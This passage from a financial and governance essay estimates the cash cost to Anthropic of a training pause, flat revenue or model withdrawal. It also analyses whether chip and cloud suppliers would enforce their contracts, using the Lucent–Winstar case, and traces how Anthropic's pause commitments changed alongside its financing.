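|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments, September 30, 2026 | $131.9 billion | Reported |
| Proceeds of the November share sales | $117.6 billion before fees | Calculated from the terms |
| Revenue | $17 billion a quarter | Reported for the third quarter; assumed to continue |
| Payments due by September 2027 | $70.7 billion | Reported; assumed to fall evenly over the year |
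| Payments due by the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion | Reported |
| Other running costs | $5.7 billion a quarter | Calculated for the third quarter; assumed to continue |
| Research share of computing | 80% | Calculated for the first half of 2026 |
| Part of research computing that a training pause stops | 50% | Assumed |

At the end of September, Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Sean. It could also borrow $14.8 billion under existing credit lines. The estimates below exclude this credit because lenders often set conditions that a borrower in trouble can't meet.

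In its November listing, Anthropic (2026) offered 956 million of its own shares at $83, and its banks then used an option to buy 147 million more. Those shares brought in $91.6 billion, and the private sale added $26.0 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives a larger total because it includes about $2 billion that went to existing shareholders. Altogether, Anthropic had roughly $249.5 billion to draw on.

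Other running costs can be estimated by subtraction. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16,956 million. Adding the $567 million loss puts total costs at $17.5 billion. Of that, $9.9 billion went to computing and infrastructure, and $2.0 billion was a charge for a donation matching program, which used no cash. That leaves about $5.7 billion for salaries, sales and everything else. The cash cost is probably lower, since employees receive part of their pay in shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, despite reporting an operating loss.

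The $70.7 billion averages $17.7 billion a quarter, nearly 80% more than the third quarter's computing bill, so payments probably start below that average and rise during the year. Spreading them evenly makes a pause look harder to afford than it would be in late 2026, and easier than it would be in mid-2027.

### How much computing a training pause would idle

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Kahn. Research was 80% of the total.

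Together, the two amounts equal 74% of first-half revenue, but Anthropic's reported computing and infrastructure spending was only 55% of revenue, or about $9 billion. The $9.7 billion may include research costs that Anthropic classifies differently elsewhere. If the true total was $9 billion and serving customers took $2.4 billion, research accounted for 73%. Either way, Anthropic was using roughly three-quarters or more of its computing budget to develop models.

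A training pause wouldn't idle all of that. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, but continued other research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Safety research needs chips too, and may need more of them during a pause. Anthropic doesn't publish how it divides its research computing between training more capable models and everything else, so the 50% in the table is a guess. If it's right, a training pause would idle 40% of Anthropic's computing.

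Over 90 days, $17.4 billion of the $70.7 billion falls due, and 40% of that is $7.0 billion. Anthropic could recover some of this money by using the chips for other work.

Customers would use only a limited amount of extra capacity. If Anthropic gave them every research chip, its serving capacity would be about five times what it is now. Giving them a quarter of the idle chips would raise it by half. That may be realistic, since revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, but demand would have to grow that much within weeks.

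Replacing short-term rentals could save more per chip. Rijo reports that $5.0 billion of the third-quarter computing bill came from short-term commitments, which Anthropic says cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. If short-term capacity costs one and a half times as much, chips that cost $3.3 billion under long contracts could replace all the short-term capacity.

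Anthropic would struggle to get out of the rentals in time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) describes the original agreement with SpaceX, under which Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion a quarter at full price. SpaceX may well account for most of the short-term bill. But canceling takes 90 days' notice, as long as the pause itself, so Anthropic would save nothing before it resumed training and would then be without chips it needed.

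If Anthropic instead paused for a year after the initial periods of the expanded SpaceXAI contracts had ended, it could give notice at the start and avoid about nine months of rent. At $3.1 billion a month, that is about $28 billion.

The effect of subletting is harder to estimate because the chip prices are redacted, so outsiders can't compare them with what a subtenant might offer. Some contracts may also forbid subletting.

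### Case A: a 90-day training pause

At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would take in $16.6 billion over 90 days, against the $17.4 billion due to suppliers. With another $5.6 billion in running costs, it would draw $6.4 billion from its cash, less than 3% of the $249.5 billion. Anthropic would have passed this test easily even before the listing. If revenue held steady and Anthropic canceled nothing, a six-week pause would use about $3 billion of cash and a full year about $25.5 billion.

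Most of this spending would happen without a pause, so it isn't the cost of pausing. The formula starts with lost revenue, which Anthropic has given little help in estimating. *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (Mercer, 2026) reports a warning in the company's prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and affect revenue growth.

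Suppose the delayed model would have added $5.4 billion of revenue a quarter, as much as Anthropic's entire increase between the second and third quarters. If the model arrives 90 days late and nothing else changes, Anthropic loses $5.4 billion of revenue once, months after the pause, when the model would have been on sale.

The milestone term is also a guess, because the revenue and capacity targets are redacted. If one $5 billion installment arrives a quarter late and the money is worth 9% a year to Anthropic, the delay costs $0.1 billion. We assume the pause triggers no penalties, since Anthropic keeps paying its bills. The table varies the other two terms.

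| Revenue the delayed model would add each quarter | No idle capacity reused or resold | 25% at cost | 50% at cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.7 billion | $2.8 billion | $1.1 billion | Saves $0.7 billion |
| $5.4 billion | $5.5 billion | $3.8 billion | $2.0 billion |
| $10.8 billion | $10.9 billion | $9.2 billion | $7.4 billion |

"At cost" means Anthropic earns or saves as much from each reused chip as it pays for the chip. In the middle of the table, a 90-day training pause costs $3.8 billion, about three weeks of revenue.

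These results depend heavily on Anthropic catching up with its original schedule after the pause. If new models would have kept adding $5.4 billion to quarterly revenue every quarter, and all of them now arrive 90 days late, each later quarter's revenue is $5.4 billion lower than it would have been on the original schedule, a loss of $43 billion over two years. Anthropic would still be growing and could still pay its suppliers, so the cash test wouldn't show the loss.

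The revenue term also depends on what rivals do. It would be larger if they kept training and won customers for good, and could be quite small if they paused too.

Anthropic's postponement gives a rough check. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining of the next model would start at least six weeks late, with a further delay possible if safety and security hadn't improved enough by January. Under the assumptions behind the $3.8 billion estimate, six weeks would cost a little under $2 billion. *Anthropic hits pause on its next AI model to improve safety* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. At the listing valuation of about $1.5 trillion, that is a gain of more than $100 billion.

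Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to do much harm. We can't tell whether they were rewarding it, because Amodei published a long policy essay the same day and rumors about an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption had spread over the weekend. The formula leaves out share prices because a higher price makes Anthropic's shareholders richer but brings the company cash only when it sells more shares.

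### Case B: revenue stays flat until 2030

A much longer training pause could leave Anthropic with aging models and no growth. Growth could also stop without a pause. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is close to saturation.

At $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic would take in $289 billion from October 2026 to the end of 2030. It has $451.6 billion of payments due in that time, which leaves a gap of about $163 billion before salaries and other costs. Anthropic says in its registration statement that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments.

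Anthropic's cash would cover that gap with $87 billion to spare. But its other running costs, at $5.7 billion a quarter, would add up to $97 billion over the same period. That would leave it about $10 billion short, and it would run out of cash in the last months of 2030. Its undrawn credit or the interest on its cash could cover the shortfall, while price cuts or taxes could widen it.

| Revenue growth per quarter | Revenue to the end of 2030 | Cash left at the end of 2030 |
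|---|---|---|
| −5% | $188 billion | $111 billion short |
| −2% | $242 billion | $57 billion short |
| 0% | $289 billion | $10 billion short |
| 2% | $347 billion | $48 billion |
| 5% | $461 billion | $162 billion |

The table holds other running costs fixed, although a growing company would probably spend more. Revenue would have to grow by about 4.8% a quarter, or 21% a year, to cover the commitments without using any cash. To cover other running costs as well, it would have to grow by about 30% a year. Both rates would be fast for most companies, but they are far below the 47% that Anthropic achieved in the third quarter alone.

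According to EconoTimes, Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its capacity around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, meaning it expects to do better about nine times out of ten. Anthropic hasn't published the growth rate in that scenario and has signed large contracts since then, so outsiders can't tell whether it could still pay if revenue stopped growing.

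Anthropic could owe less if it got out of some contracts. *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI infrastructure commitments* (Walker, 2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total in the November 2 filing came from agreements that were conditional or that a party could terminate. Only $4.3 billion of this was due in the first 12 months, so ending these agreements would barely reduce the amount due in a short pause. It isn't clear how Anthropic counted the SpaceXAI contracts, since their rent alone would exceed $4.3 billion in two months. If the $70.7 billion already excludes rent that Anthropic could cancel, canceling wouldn't reduce it.

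The terminable and conditional agreements make up 24% of the total. If they make up the same share of what is due before 2031 and all of them end, Anthropic would owe $108 billion less over four years. The gap before other costs would fall from $163 billion to $55 billion, and Anthropic would reach 2031 with almost $100 billion in cash. This is the most favorable case, because many of the conditions concern whether a supplier can obtain financing, buildings or permits, and Anthropic can't invoke them just because it wants to stop.

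The rest is harder to cancel. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) describes an earlier draft of the prospectus, which included $161.2 billion of equipment leases connected with Broadcom that neither side could cancel unless the other defaulted.

The $451.6 billion excludes some likely payments. Walker reports that Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements without a fixed price. If $100 billion of that were spread evenly over 2028 to 2030 and revenue stayed flat, Anthropic would run out of cash about a year earlier, around the end of 2029.

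The cost formula is of little use over such a long period because its result depends mostly on a guess about growth several years ahead. If Anthropic would otherwise have grown by 5% a quarter, flat revenue would cost it $172 billion in sales by the end of 2030. If it would have grown by 10% a quarter, the loss would be $469 billion. The cash test does not require an estimate of what Anthropic would have earned without the pause.

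### Case C: Anthropic withdraws its models

If Anthropic withdrew every model for 90 days, its revenue would fall to zero, but it would still owe suppliers $17.4 billion and have $5.6 billion of other costs. It would use $23 billion of cash, three to four times as much as in a training pause of the same length. It could give its serving chips to researchers in the meantime, but that wouldn't reduce these costs.

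Some customers might not come back after a pause. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, Kahn reports. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver, less than two-thirds of third-quarter revenue. Those contracts offer little protection in a release pause, because Anthropic would generally have to deliver the services to earn the money.

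Suppose revenue returns at 80% of its old level, rises to 85%, 90% and 95% over the next three quarters, and recovers fully after a year. Anthropic then loses $17 billion during the pause and another $8.5 billion afterward. Suppose also that it misses Google's revenue targets and receives the remaining $10 billion one year late, and that Broadcom charges its higher interest rate on $2 billion of notes for five years. The table compares this scenario with the middle estimate from Case A.

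| Part of the formula | 90-day training pause | 90-day withdrawal of all models |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost | $5.4 billion | $25.5 billion |
| Delayed milestone funding | $0.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Penalties and dearer borrowing | None | $0.7 billion |
| Spending avoided | $1.7 billion | None |
| Cost | $3.8 billion | $27.1 billion |

The contracts with investors and suppliers add little to either total. Even if both guesses about Google and Broadcom were too low by half, the withdrawal would cost less than $29 billion. Lost sales make up 94% of that cost. Suppliers' terms matter much more in the cash test, because they require payments even after revenue has stopped.

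Anthropic could also withdraw only some models or restrict who may use them. The next table shows how long its cash would last if a release pause began in October 2026 and the lost revenue never returned. In this calculation, Anthropic keeps paying every supplier and cuts no other costs.

| Share of revenue lost | Using only the cash it had in September | With the November share sales |
|---|---|---|
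| 25% | 24 months | 40 months |
| 50% | 20 months | 34 months |
| 100% | 15 months | 25 months |

With no revenue at all, Anthropic could therefore pay its bills for about two years, ten months longer than without the share sales. No responsible board would let its cash run that low, and suppliers would probably ask for new terms well before then. But Anthropic could still pay its bills if a withdrawal lasted only a few months and most customers returned.

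A later withdrawal would use up the money faster because the payments increase. If the same complete withdrawal began in October 2027 and Anthropic still had $249.5 billion, the money would last about 21 months instead of 25. Paying some chip rent with Broadcom's notes could make it last longer.

### What would change for OpenAI

OpenAI hasn't published the accounts needed for the same calculation. It confidentially submitted a registration statement on June 8, 2026, according to PitchBook (2026), and said at the time that a listing might "be a while", as quoted in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. It was still private in early December.

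The public figures are mostly investments and contract totals, such as the $250 billion OpenAI promised to spend on Azure and the $138 billion it promised Amazon. They don't include audited figures for OpenAI's cash, a yearly payment schedule, or the split between research and serving customers.

Uncertainty about the payment schedule alone can double the estimate. If OpenAI spends its $250 billion with Microsoft evenly, $12.3 billion falls due during a 90-day pause if the spending is spread over five years, and $6.2 billion if it is spread over ten. Amazon's newer eight-year, $100 billion contract would add about $3.1 billion. OpenAI would also owe money to other suppliers, and the timing of those payments is just as uncertain.

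Two parts of the calculation would probably matter more for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Because of AMD's warrant, the milestone term is a real loss if OpenAI stops buying chips. OpenAI also relies more on private investors because it isn't publicly listed, so its cash test may depend on whether it can complete another funding round during the pause. That test should count Amazon's conditional $35 billion only if OpenAI could still meet the conditions.

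Withdrawing OpenAI's models would stop the revenue that pays for computing and make a listing or private share sale harder. A short training pause would leave current sales in place. To apply the cash test properly, an outsider would need OpenAI's cash balance and the payments due over the next 12 months, the two figures that made Case A possible for Anthropic.

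## How to judge whether suppliers would enforce their terms

The estimates above assume that every supplier collects whatever its contract allows. This assumption matters little for a 90-day training pause, because Anthropic could pay its bills without asking for concessions. A supplier faces a choice only when a lab wants something its contract doesn't provide, such as six months without rent or a later deadline for a tranche of shares. The supplier can then insist on the terms or grant forbearance, which means giving up or postponing a right it could enforce.

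### Hostages and repeated rescue

The economist Oliver Williamson explained in *Credible Commitments* (1983) why suppliers want harsh terms. A supplier that builds equipment for one customer can lose most of its investment if the customer walks away. The customer can make its promise to buy more believable by putting up something it would lose if it broke the promise. Williamson called this a hostage, after the family members rulers once handed over to secure treaties. The best hostage is something the giver values highly but that is nearly worthless to the holder. In Williamson's example, a king who loves two daughters equally should send the plainer one, because the captor will be less tempted to keep her.

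In AI deals, both sides have something to lose if the deal fails. A lab promises to pay for what it ordered whether or not it uses it, and it stands to lose shares it hasn't yet earned. A supplier that owns part of the lab would reduce the value of its own stake by driving the lab into bankruptcy, and it may be unable to sell that stake first. In July 2026, Nvidia held about $48 billion of shares and similar securities in listed companies, and short-term restrictions prevented it from freely selling $36.9 billion of them.

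AMD might gain by enforcing the deadlines in the warrant it gave OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI misses the deadline for the last tranche when AMD's shares trade at $600. Under the equal tranches assumed earlier, AMD avoids issuing $16 billion of stock if it lets the tranche lapse. Extending the deadline might bring in another gigawatt of orders. If AMD received half of the gigawatt's $50 billion to $60 billion cost and kept half of that after production costs, it would earn $12.5 billion to $15 billion. That is less than the stock is worth, so AMD would do better to let the tranche lapse. At $200 a share, the tranche is worth only $5.3 billion, and AMD should extend. AMD is therefore most likely to enforce the deadline in a boom, when OpenAI has the most to lose.

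János Kornai, a Hungarian economist, studied the opposite puzzle of why backers so often keep paying for a failing enterprise. In the 1970s he saw Hungarian state companies lose money year after year and receive subsidies, tax relief or fresh credit. He called this a soft budget constraint. Managers who expected a rescue had little reason to limit their spending. Kornai put much of the blame on a protective state, but Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995) that lenders who care only about profit can fall into the same habit. With invented numbers, their argument goes like this:

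1. A lender puts $10 into a project without knowing whether it will be quick or slow.
2. The project turns out to be slow. It needs another $10 and will then repay $15. If the lender stops now, it gets nothing.
3. The first $10 is gone either way, so the lender is choosing between spending $10 to get $15 and getting nothing. It pays.
4. In all, the lender has spent $20 to get $15, a deal it would have refused at the start. Borrowers can foresee step 3, so a threat to cut them off doesn't deter them.

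Dewatripont and Maskin also found that rescue is less likely when credit comes from many small lenders. A lender without the second $10 has to bring in a partner and share the repayment, which gives it less reason to monitor the project and makes continuing less profitable. Anthropic's many creditors face a related problem. If Amazon gave Anthropic a rent holiday, Anthropic could use the money it saved to pay its landlords and Google, so each creditor would rather another offered relief first.

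The theory only partly fits a pause, because the borrower in the model wants money to continue, while a pausing lab wants permission to stop. A backer that mainly wants its rent can treat the two requests alike as long as it expects the lab to resume payments, but a chipmaker that earns its profit on the lab's next order can't.

### When waiting pays

In this example with invented numbers, a lab owes a supplier $10 over the rest of a contract and asks to stop paying during a pause. If the supplier waits, it eventually collects either $10 or nothing, since by then the chips will be too old to be worth much. If it ends the contract now, it can rent the chips to someone else for $8 when capacity is scarce, or $3 when there is a glut. In the last column, the supplier also owns shares in the lab, which lose $3 of value if it ends the contract.

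| Pause and market | Chance the lab pays later | Supplier waits | Supplier ends the contract | Supplier ends the contract and owns shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and announced, scarce capacity | 90% | $9 | $8 | $5 |
| Short and announced, glut | 90% | $9 | $3 | $0 |
| Open-ended, scarce capacity | 60% | $6 | $8 | $5 |
| Open-ended, glut | 40% | $4 | $3 | $0 |

A supplier without shares waits in every case except an open-ended pause while capacity is scarce. A supplier with shares waits in all four. The general rule is to wait if:

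chance of payment × amount owed > resale value − loss on shares

When capacity is scarce, a supplier that owns no shares in the lab needs to be at least 80% sure that the lab will pay. Owning shares lowers that threshold to 50%.

When chips are scarce, a lab that loses its contract may not owe much, because rent from a new tenant reduces its debt. But it loses its place in the queue for chips, which is serious if it plans to resume training in six months. When there is a glut, the supplier has little reason to take the chips back but good reason to keep its claim for the full rent. If the supplier holds off on enforcing its terms, the lab will still have to pay later, and probably pay more.

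An announced end date also makes it easier for a supplier to wait. A cloud provider that knows a lab will be back in three months can rent the chips to other customers until then, while an open-ended pause gives it no return date to plan around. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining in November was somewhere in between, since it was set to last six weeks or more and could be extended.

A lab may find it easier to get a series of short extensions than one long pause. After the first three months, the supplier can't recover what it has already given up, and it faces the same choice again with older chips that would fetch less from another tenant. A lab might get two years this way, one quarter at a time. A supplier that expected this might refuse the first request or charge a lot to grant it.

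### When a shareholder presses for growth

Owning shares makes a supplier reluctant to bankrupt a lab, but it doesn't necessarily make the supplier want a pause. That depends on how its stake compares with its profit from sales.

Nvidia's revised deal gave it $30 billion of OpenAI shares, if it has paid for them all. If Nvidia received half the cost of a gigawatt and kept its usual gross margin of about 75%, one more gigawatt would bring it $19 billion to $23 billion of gross profit. If OpenAI built that gigawatt too soon and an accident with the resulting model halved OpenAI's value, Nvidia would lose $15 billion on its shares, which is less than the gross profit from the extra gigawatt. Nvidia would have much more at risk if the accident also hurt demand for chips.

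Amazon is in nearly the reverse position with Anthropic. Its stake in the lab matters far more to it than its profit on the lab's cloud spending, so it should care most about whether a pause helps or hurts Anthropic's long-term value. It would grant a delay if it thought that would protect the lab, but would press for growth if it expected rivals to take Anthropic's customers permanently.

Nvidia has a strong motive to press a lab only when it can't sell the chips to somebody else. As of its July report, it was still short of some supplies, so a delayed OpenAI order could have gone to another buyer. But its supply commitments then rose from $279 billion in July to $390 billion in October (박, 2026, *엔비디아, AI 투자 '옥석 가리기'…"실제 수요·자금력 따질 것*). The products it sold in the October quarter cost about $29 billion to make, so the new total equals more than three years of production at that rate. Nvidia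 expects to use the supplies faster than that, since it forecast in August that sales would grow 70% in its next fiscal year (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). If customers bought less than it expected, Nvidia would own many parts it couldn't sell and would have a much stronger motive to press a lab that had stopped expanding.

A supplier can pressure a lab without enforcing any clause. It can offer the next generation of chips to other customers first, decline to invest in the lab's next funding round, or agree to a delay in exchange for a bigger order. If the lab then resumed building, outsiders might never learn why.

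### What Lucent did to Winstar

Lucent and Nortel, two of the biggest makers of telephone equipment, lent heavily to their customers in the boom that ended around 2000. Lucent had promised about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of its yearly revenue. Nortel had promised about $3.1 billion, and customers had drawn about $1.4 billion of it. Most of the borrowers were young telecom companies with little revenue. In *Is there an AI bubble?*, Francis calls this the closest parallel to the AI deals because the equipment makers booked the sales as revenue and later wrote off the loans.

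The best-documented default is that of Winstar, which used rooftop antennas to connect office buildings to its network. In 1998, Lucent agreed to finance up to $2 billion of the construction. In 2000, while Winstar was still losing money, the two companies signed a new credit agreement. So far, Lucent seems to be acting like Dewatripont and Maskin's lender, who keeps lending because stopping would waste the money already spent.

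But a US appeals court, in *In re Winstar Communications* (2009), upheld findings that Lucent had also made Winstar order equipment well before Winstar needed it, so that Lucent could report higher sales. Lucent had been a patient lender until a shortage of orders led it to put pressure on Winstar, even though Lucent would suffer if the loans went bad.

In December 2000, Winstar borrowed about $200 million from another equipment maker, Siemens, and paid $188.2 million to Lucent. Lucent was in financial trouble itself by then, and in February 2001 it arranged $6.5 billion of bank credit. That spring it refused to advance Winstar any more money. Winstar missed about $75 million of interest payments and filed for bankruptcy on April 18, owing Lucent roughly $700 million. That December, the telephone company IDT bought most of Winstar's business for $42.5 million. Even if Lucent had received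 all of that, it would have recovered about 6% of what it was owed.

The payoff table suggests that Lucent should have waited, because there was a glut and nobody wanted the equipment. Lucent may have thought that Winstar had almost no chance of recovering. Lucent was also short of cash, and a supplier that needs cash can't wait even when waiting would bring in more money. It set aside about $2.2 billion for bad debts and customer loans in the fiscal year that ended in September 2001.

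The court also made Lucent return the $188.2 million. In a US bankruptcy, other creditors can generally recover payments that the failed company made in its last 90 days, and Winstar had paid Lucent earlier than that. But the period is a year for payments to insiders, and the court treated Lucent as an insider because it had exercised control over Winstar's decisions. A chipmaker or cloud provider that dictated a struggling lab's purchases would run the same risk, which gives it a reason to avoid exercising that much control.

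### Where the comparison fails

Nvidia has enough money to be patient with a customer that pauses. It earned $65.3 billion in the October quarter, whereas Lucent lost $16.2 billion in fiscal 2001. Nvidia had $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities at the end of July. It would take a collapse in chip sales, not just one customer's pause, to put Nvidia in Lucent's position of early 2001.

The labs are also stronger customers than Winstar was. Winstar had about $760 million of revenue in all of 2000, while Anthropic had about $17 billion in one quarter of 2026. A lab with that much revenue can pause training and keep paying its suppliers, so they may never have to choose between rescuing it and enforcing their terms. A release pause would make the lab more comparable to Winstar, because its revenue would stop.

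Another difference is that Lucent mostly made loans, which come due, while much of Nvidia's support for labs is investment in their shares. A shareholder can't demand its money back when a lab misses a target. Nvidia's guarantees let it collect only from OpenAI, and only after Nvidia has paid the landlord.

The size of Nvidia's backing relative to its revenue isn't reassuring, though. In October, its guarantees and its agreements to rent unsold capacity from AI clouds totaled $150 billion, or 32% of its annualized revenue for that quarter, compared with about 24% for Lucent's loans and guarantees. Most of Nvidia's exposure won't begin until buildings open in 2028 or later, and its revenue or the market for data centers could change greatly by then.

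### The case that the ties bind weakly

Some people doubt that these ties give suppliers much influence. Francis quotes Jensen Huang as telling a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2026 that Nvidia's deals were not circular because the company puts in "a little bit of money" and much more comes back.

The available numbers support Huang on the size of Nvidia's contribution. Estrada reports that Nvidia's Colette Kress said venture investors put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026, and that companies spend about 70% of such money on computing. In roughly the same six months, Nvidia added $31 billion to its holdings in private companies, less than 8% of the venture total. Most AI companies could therefore lose Nvidia's money and still raise plenty from other investors, provided those investors didn't take Nvidia's absence as a warning.

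But Huang was answering the charge that Nvidia pays for its own sales. His argument also implies that Nvidia would not want a lab to pause. A supplier that invests little in a lab and earns a lot from its orders has much to lose if the orders stop and little to lose on its shares in the lab, so it presses for growth.

Smith (2025), in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, asks whether the deals resemble vendor financing or round-tripping, a form of sham sale. Vendor financing is an ordinary commercial practice, which is a fair reason not to treat every contract as a trap. But Lucent's loans to Winstar were also vendor financing for real equipment, so ruling out a sham sale doesn't show whether a supplier would enforce its terms.

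Nvidia's stakes stood at $99 billion in its July report, up from about $7 billion a year earlier by Francis's count. Francis describes them all as stakes in customers, but Nvidia describes them as stakes in its "ecosystem", which also includes financiers and other partners. The July report is still the most recent with full details. Nvidia has delayed its next quarterly report after finding weaknesses in its financial controls, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*. The company has found no resulting errors in its published accounts, according to Open Magazine's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses* (2026).

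In January, Nvidia's balance sheet showed about $40 billion of such holdings. Over the next six months it bought $42.4 billion more, sold $7.2 billion and recorded $23.7 billion of gains, so rising prices account for about 40% of the increase. A pause that lowered the value of AI companies would put those gains at risk. A 20% fall in the value of the holdings would cost Nvidia about $20 billion, or roughly one month of profit. The prospect of that loss would make Nvidia careful about hurting a lab, but the amount is far too small to force it to act.

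Nvidia kept buying stock in AI companies after July, but more slowly, spending about $15.7 billion in the third quarter compared with an average of $21.2 billion in each of the first two. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, found that these purchases had risen nearly twelvefold in a year and almost matched what Nvidia spent on buying back its own shares. An analyst quoted there called Nvidia "double exposed" to a slowdown, which describes its wrong-way risk.

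Nvidia is also collecting its money more slowly. *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that its customers took 60 days on average to pay in the July quarter, after eight quarters between 43 and 46 days. The extra 15 days since the previous quarter amount to about $16 billion more credit. Tunguz takes this as a sign that Nvidia will have to finance weaker buyers. The evidence for that is thin so far, because Nvidia says it gave the longer terms to customers with investment-grade credit ratings. Those are mostly large companies, and a lab benefits only indirectly when a cloud provider buys chips for it on credit. Five direct customers owed 70% of what Nvidia was waiting to collect, so it would have to take seriously a request for more time from any of them.

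These figures are only a partial answer to Huang and Smith. They show that Nvidia has more to lose from a downturn than it did a year ago and that it will wait for payment from customers it trusts, but not that it would wait for a lab that had stopped growing. Huang has since resigned, and Kress said in November that Nvidia would look very closely at the soundness of each company and its business plan before supporting it, as 박 reports. Nvidia's agreements with AI cloud providers fell from $36 billion to $32 billion that quarter. They take effect only once a provider has paid for its equipment and opened the site, and Nvidia said some could shrink or end. Nvidia has kept ways out of its agreements that Anthropic's cloud contracts don't give Anthropic.

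### Who would wait and who would enforce

A supplier is most likely to hold off on enforcing its terms when the lab names an end date, the supplier has plenty of cash and a large stake in the lab, and nobody else wants the capacity. It is most likely to enforce them when it has no stake and another tenant is waiting, or when it needs cash too badly to wait. The table applies this to the main suppliers, assuming the lab has asked for relief. The responses in the table are our judgments.

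| Supplier and lab | Short, announced pause | Open-ended pause |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Google with Anthropic | Defer payments, since their stakes matter more than the rent | Probably defer, unless they expect Anthropic to lose its customers for good |
| Broadcom with Anthropic | Accept notes in place of rent, perhaps at 13% | Accept notes up to the $42 billion limit, then demand cash |
| SpaceXAI with Anthropic | Keep the contract if Anthropic is still paying | Cancel on 90 days' notice and use or rent out the chips |
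| Nvidia with OpenAI | Agree to later orders while other buyers are waiting | Press for orders if chips start to pile up |
| AMD with OpenAI | No extension needed if there is time before 2030 | Extend when its share price is low, let shares lapse when it is high |
| Landlords and banks without shares | Claim the rent from the lab or its guarantor | End the lease once they have a better tenant |

The suppliers most likely to wait for payment can give Anthropic only limited help. If Anthropic withdrew all its models and Google, Amazon and Microsoft all let it postpone half of its minimum payments to them, its cash would last about 28 months instead of 25. By 2028 most of its bills would come from other suppliers and landlords, many of which have no stake in Anthropic to protect.

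## How to check the argument against what labs have done

Since 2023, Anthropic has made and then dropped a promise to pause, and in 2026 labs withdrew models, postponed training and cut planned capacity. These decisions give a rough check on whether suppliers' money and contracts keep labs from pausing, or labs keep going mainly because they fear losing to rivals.

### What each account predicts

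If financing ties are the main cause, a lab's promises should weaken as its commitments to suppliers grow, and the lab should mention those commitments when it explains the change. If competition is the main cause, a lab's promises should weaken when rivals don't match them, regardless of who pays for its chips.

| What to look at | If financing is the main cause | If competition is the main cause |
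|---|---|---|
| Timing | Promises weaken after large commitments | Promises weaken as rivals press ahead |
| Labs that need little outside money | They keep stronger promises | They weaken their promises too |
| Reasons labs give | Contracts, lenders and suppliers | Other labs and other countries |
| A joint pause | Labs resist it, because the rent continues | Labs accept it if rivals verifiably stop |
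| Suppliers' reaction to a delay | They object, withhold money or enforce terms | They have little to do with the decision |

The reasons labs give for not pausing are weak evidence. Executives would tend to say they would pause if their rivals did, which sounds responsible, even if the real obstacle were the rent they owe for computing, which would make the lab sound badly run. A registration statement is more useful because US law makes a company liable for leaving out important risks. Comparing labs with different sources of money would help most, but there are only a handful of labs to compare.

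The two causes can also reinforce each other. A lab reserves computing capacity years ahead partly because its rivals do. Once it has signed, losing customers to a rival is more dangerous because it must pay the same rent from less revenue.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out safeguards that the company had to have in place as its models became more capable. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, quotes the policy as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outran the safeguards. The policy also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them.

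In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced some numerical thresholds with qualitative ones. Within a week, SaferAI, an organization that grades AI companies' risk management, cut Anthropic's rating from "moderate" to "weak". On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 replaced the pause commitment with nonbinding goals and regular risk reports. According to the newsletter Memorandum, the new policy calls for a pause only if Anthropic leads the field and the risk of catastrophe is material.

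Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave competition as the reason. According to Fortune (2026), he told *Time* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training while competitors pressed ahead. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that GovAI, an AI governance research organization, largely accepted that argument but warned that companies which had copied Anthropic's policy might follow its retreat.

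| Date | Anthropic's position on pausing | Financing around that time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | The first policy implies a training pause if safeguards fall behind | Worth about $4 billion; Amazon announces its first investment |
| October 2024 | Version 2.0 loosens some thresholds | Amazon doubles its investment to $8 billion a month later |
| February 2026 | Version 3.0 drops the commitment | Raises $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation, three months after promising Microsoft $30 billion |
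| April 2026 | No change | Promises Amazon more than $100 billion; Google offers up to $40 billion |
| June 2026 | Favors having the option of a coordinated pause | Files a draft for its listing, soon after raising $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation |
| November 2026 | Postpones pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | Lists its shares; owes $900.9 billion over time |

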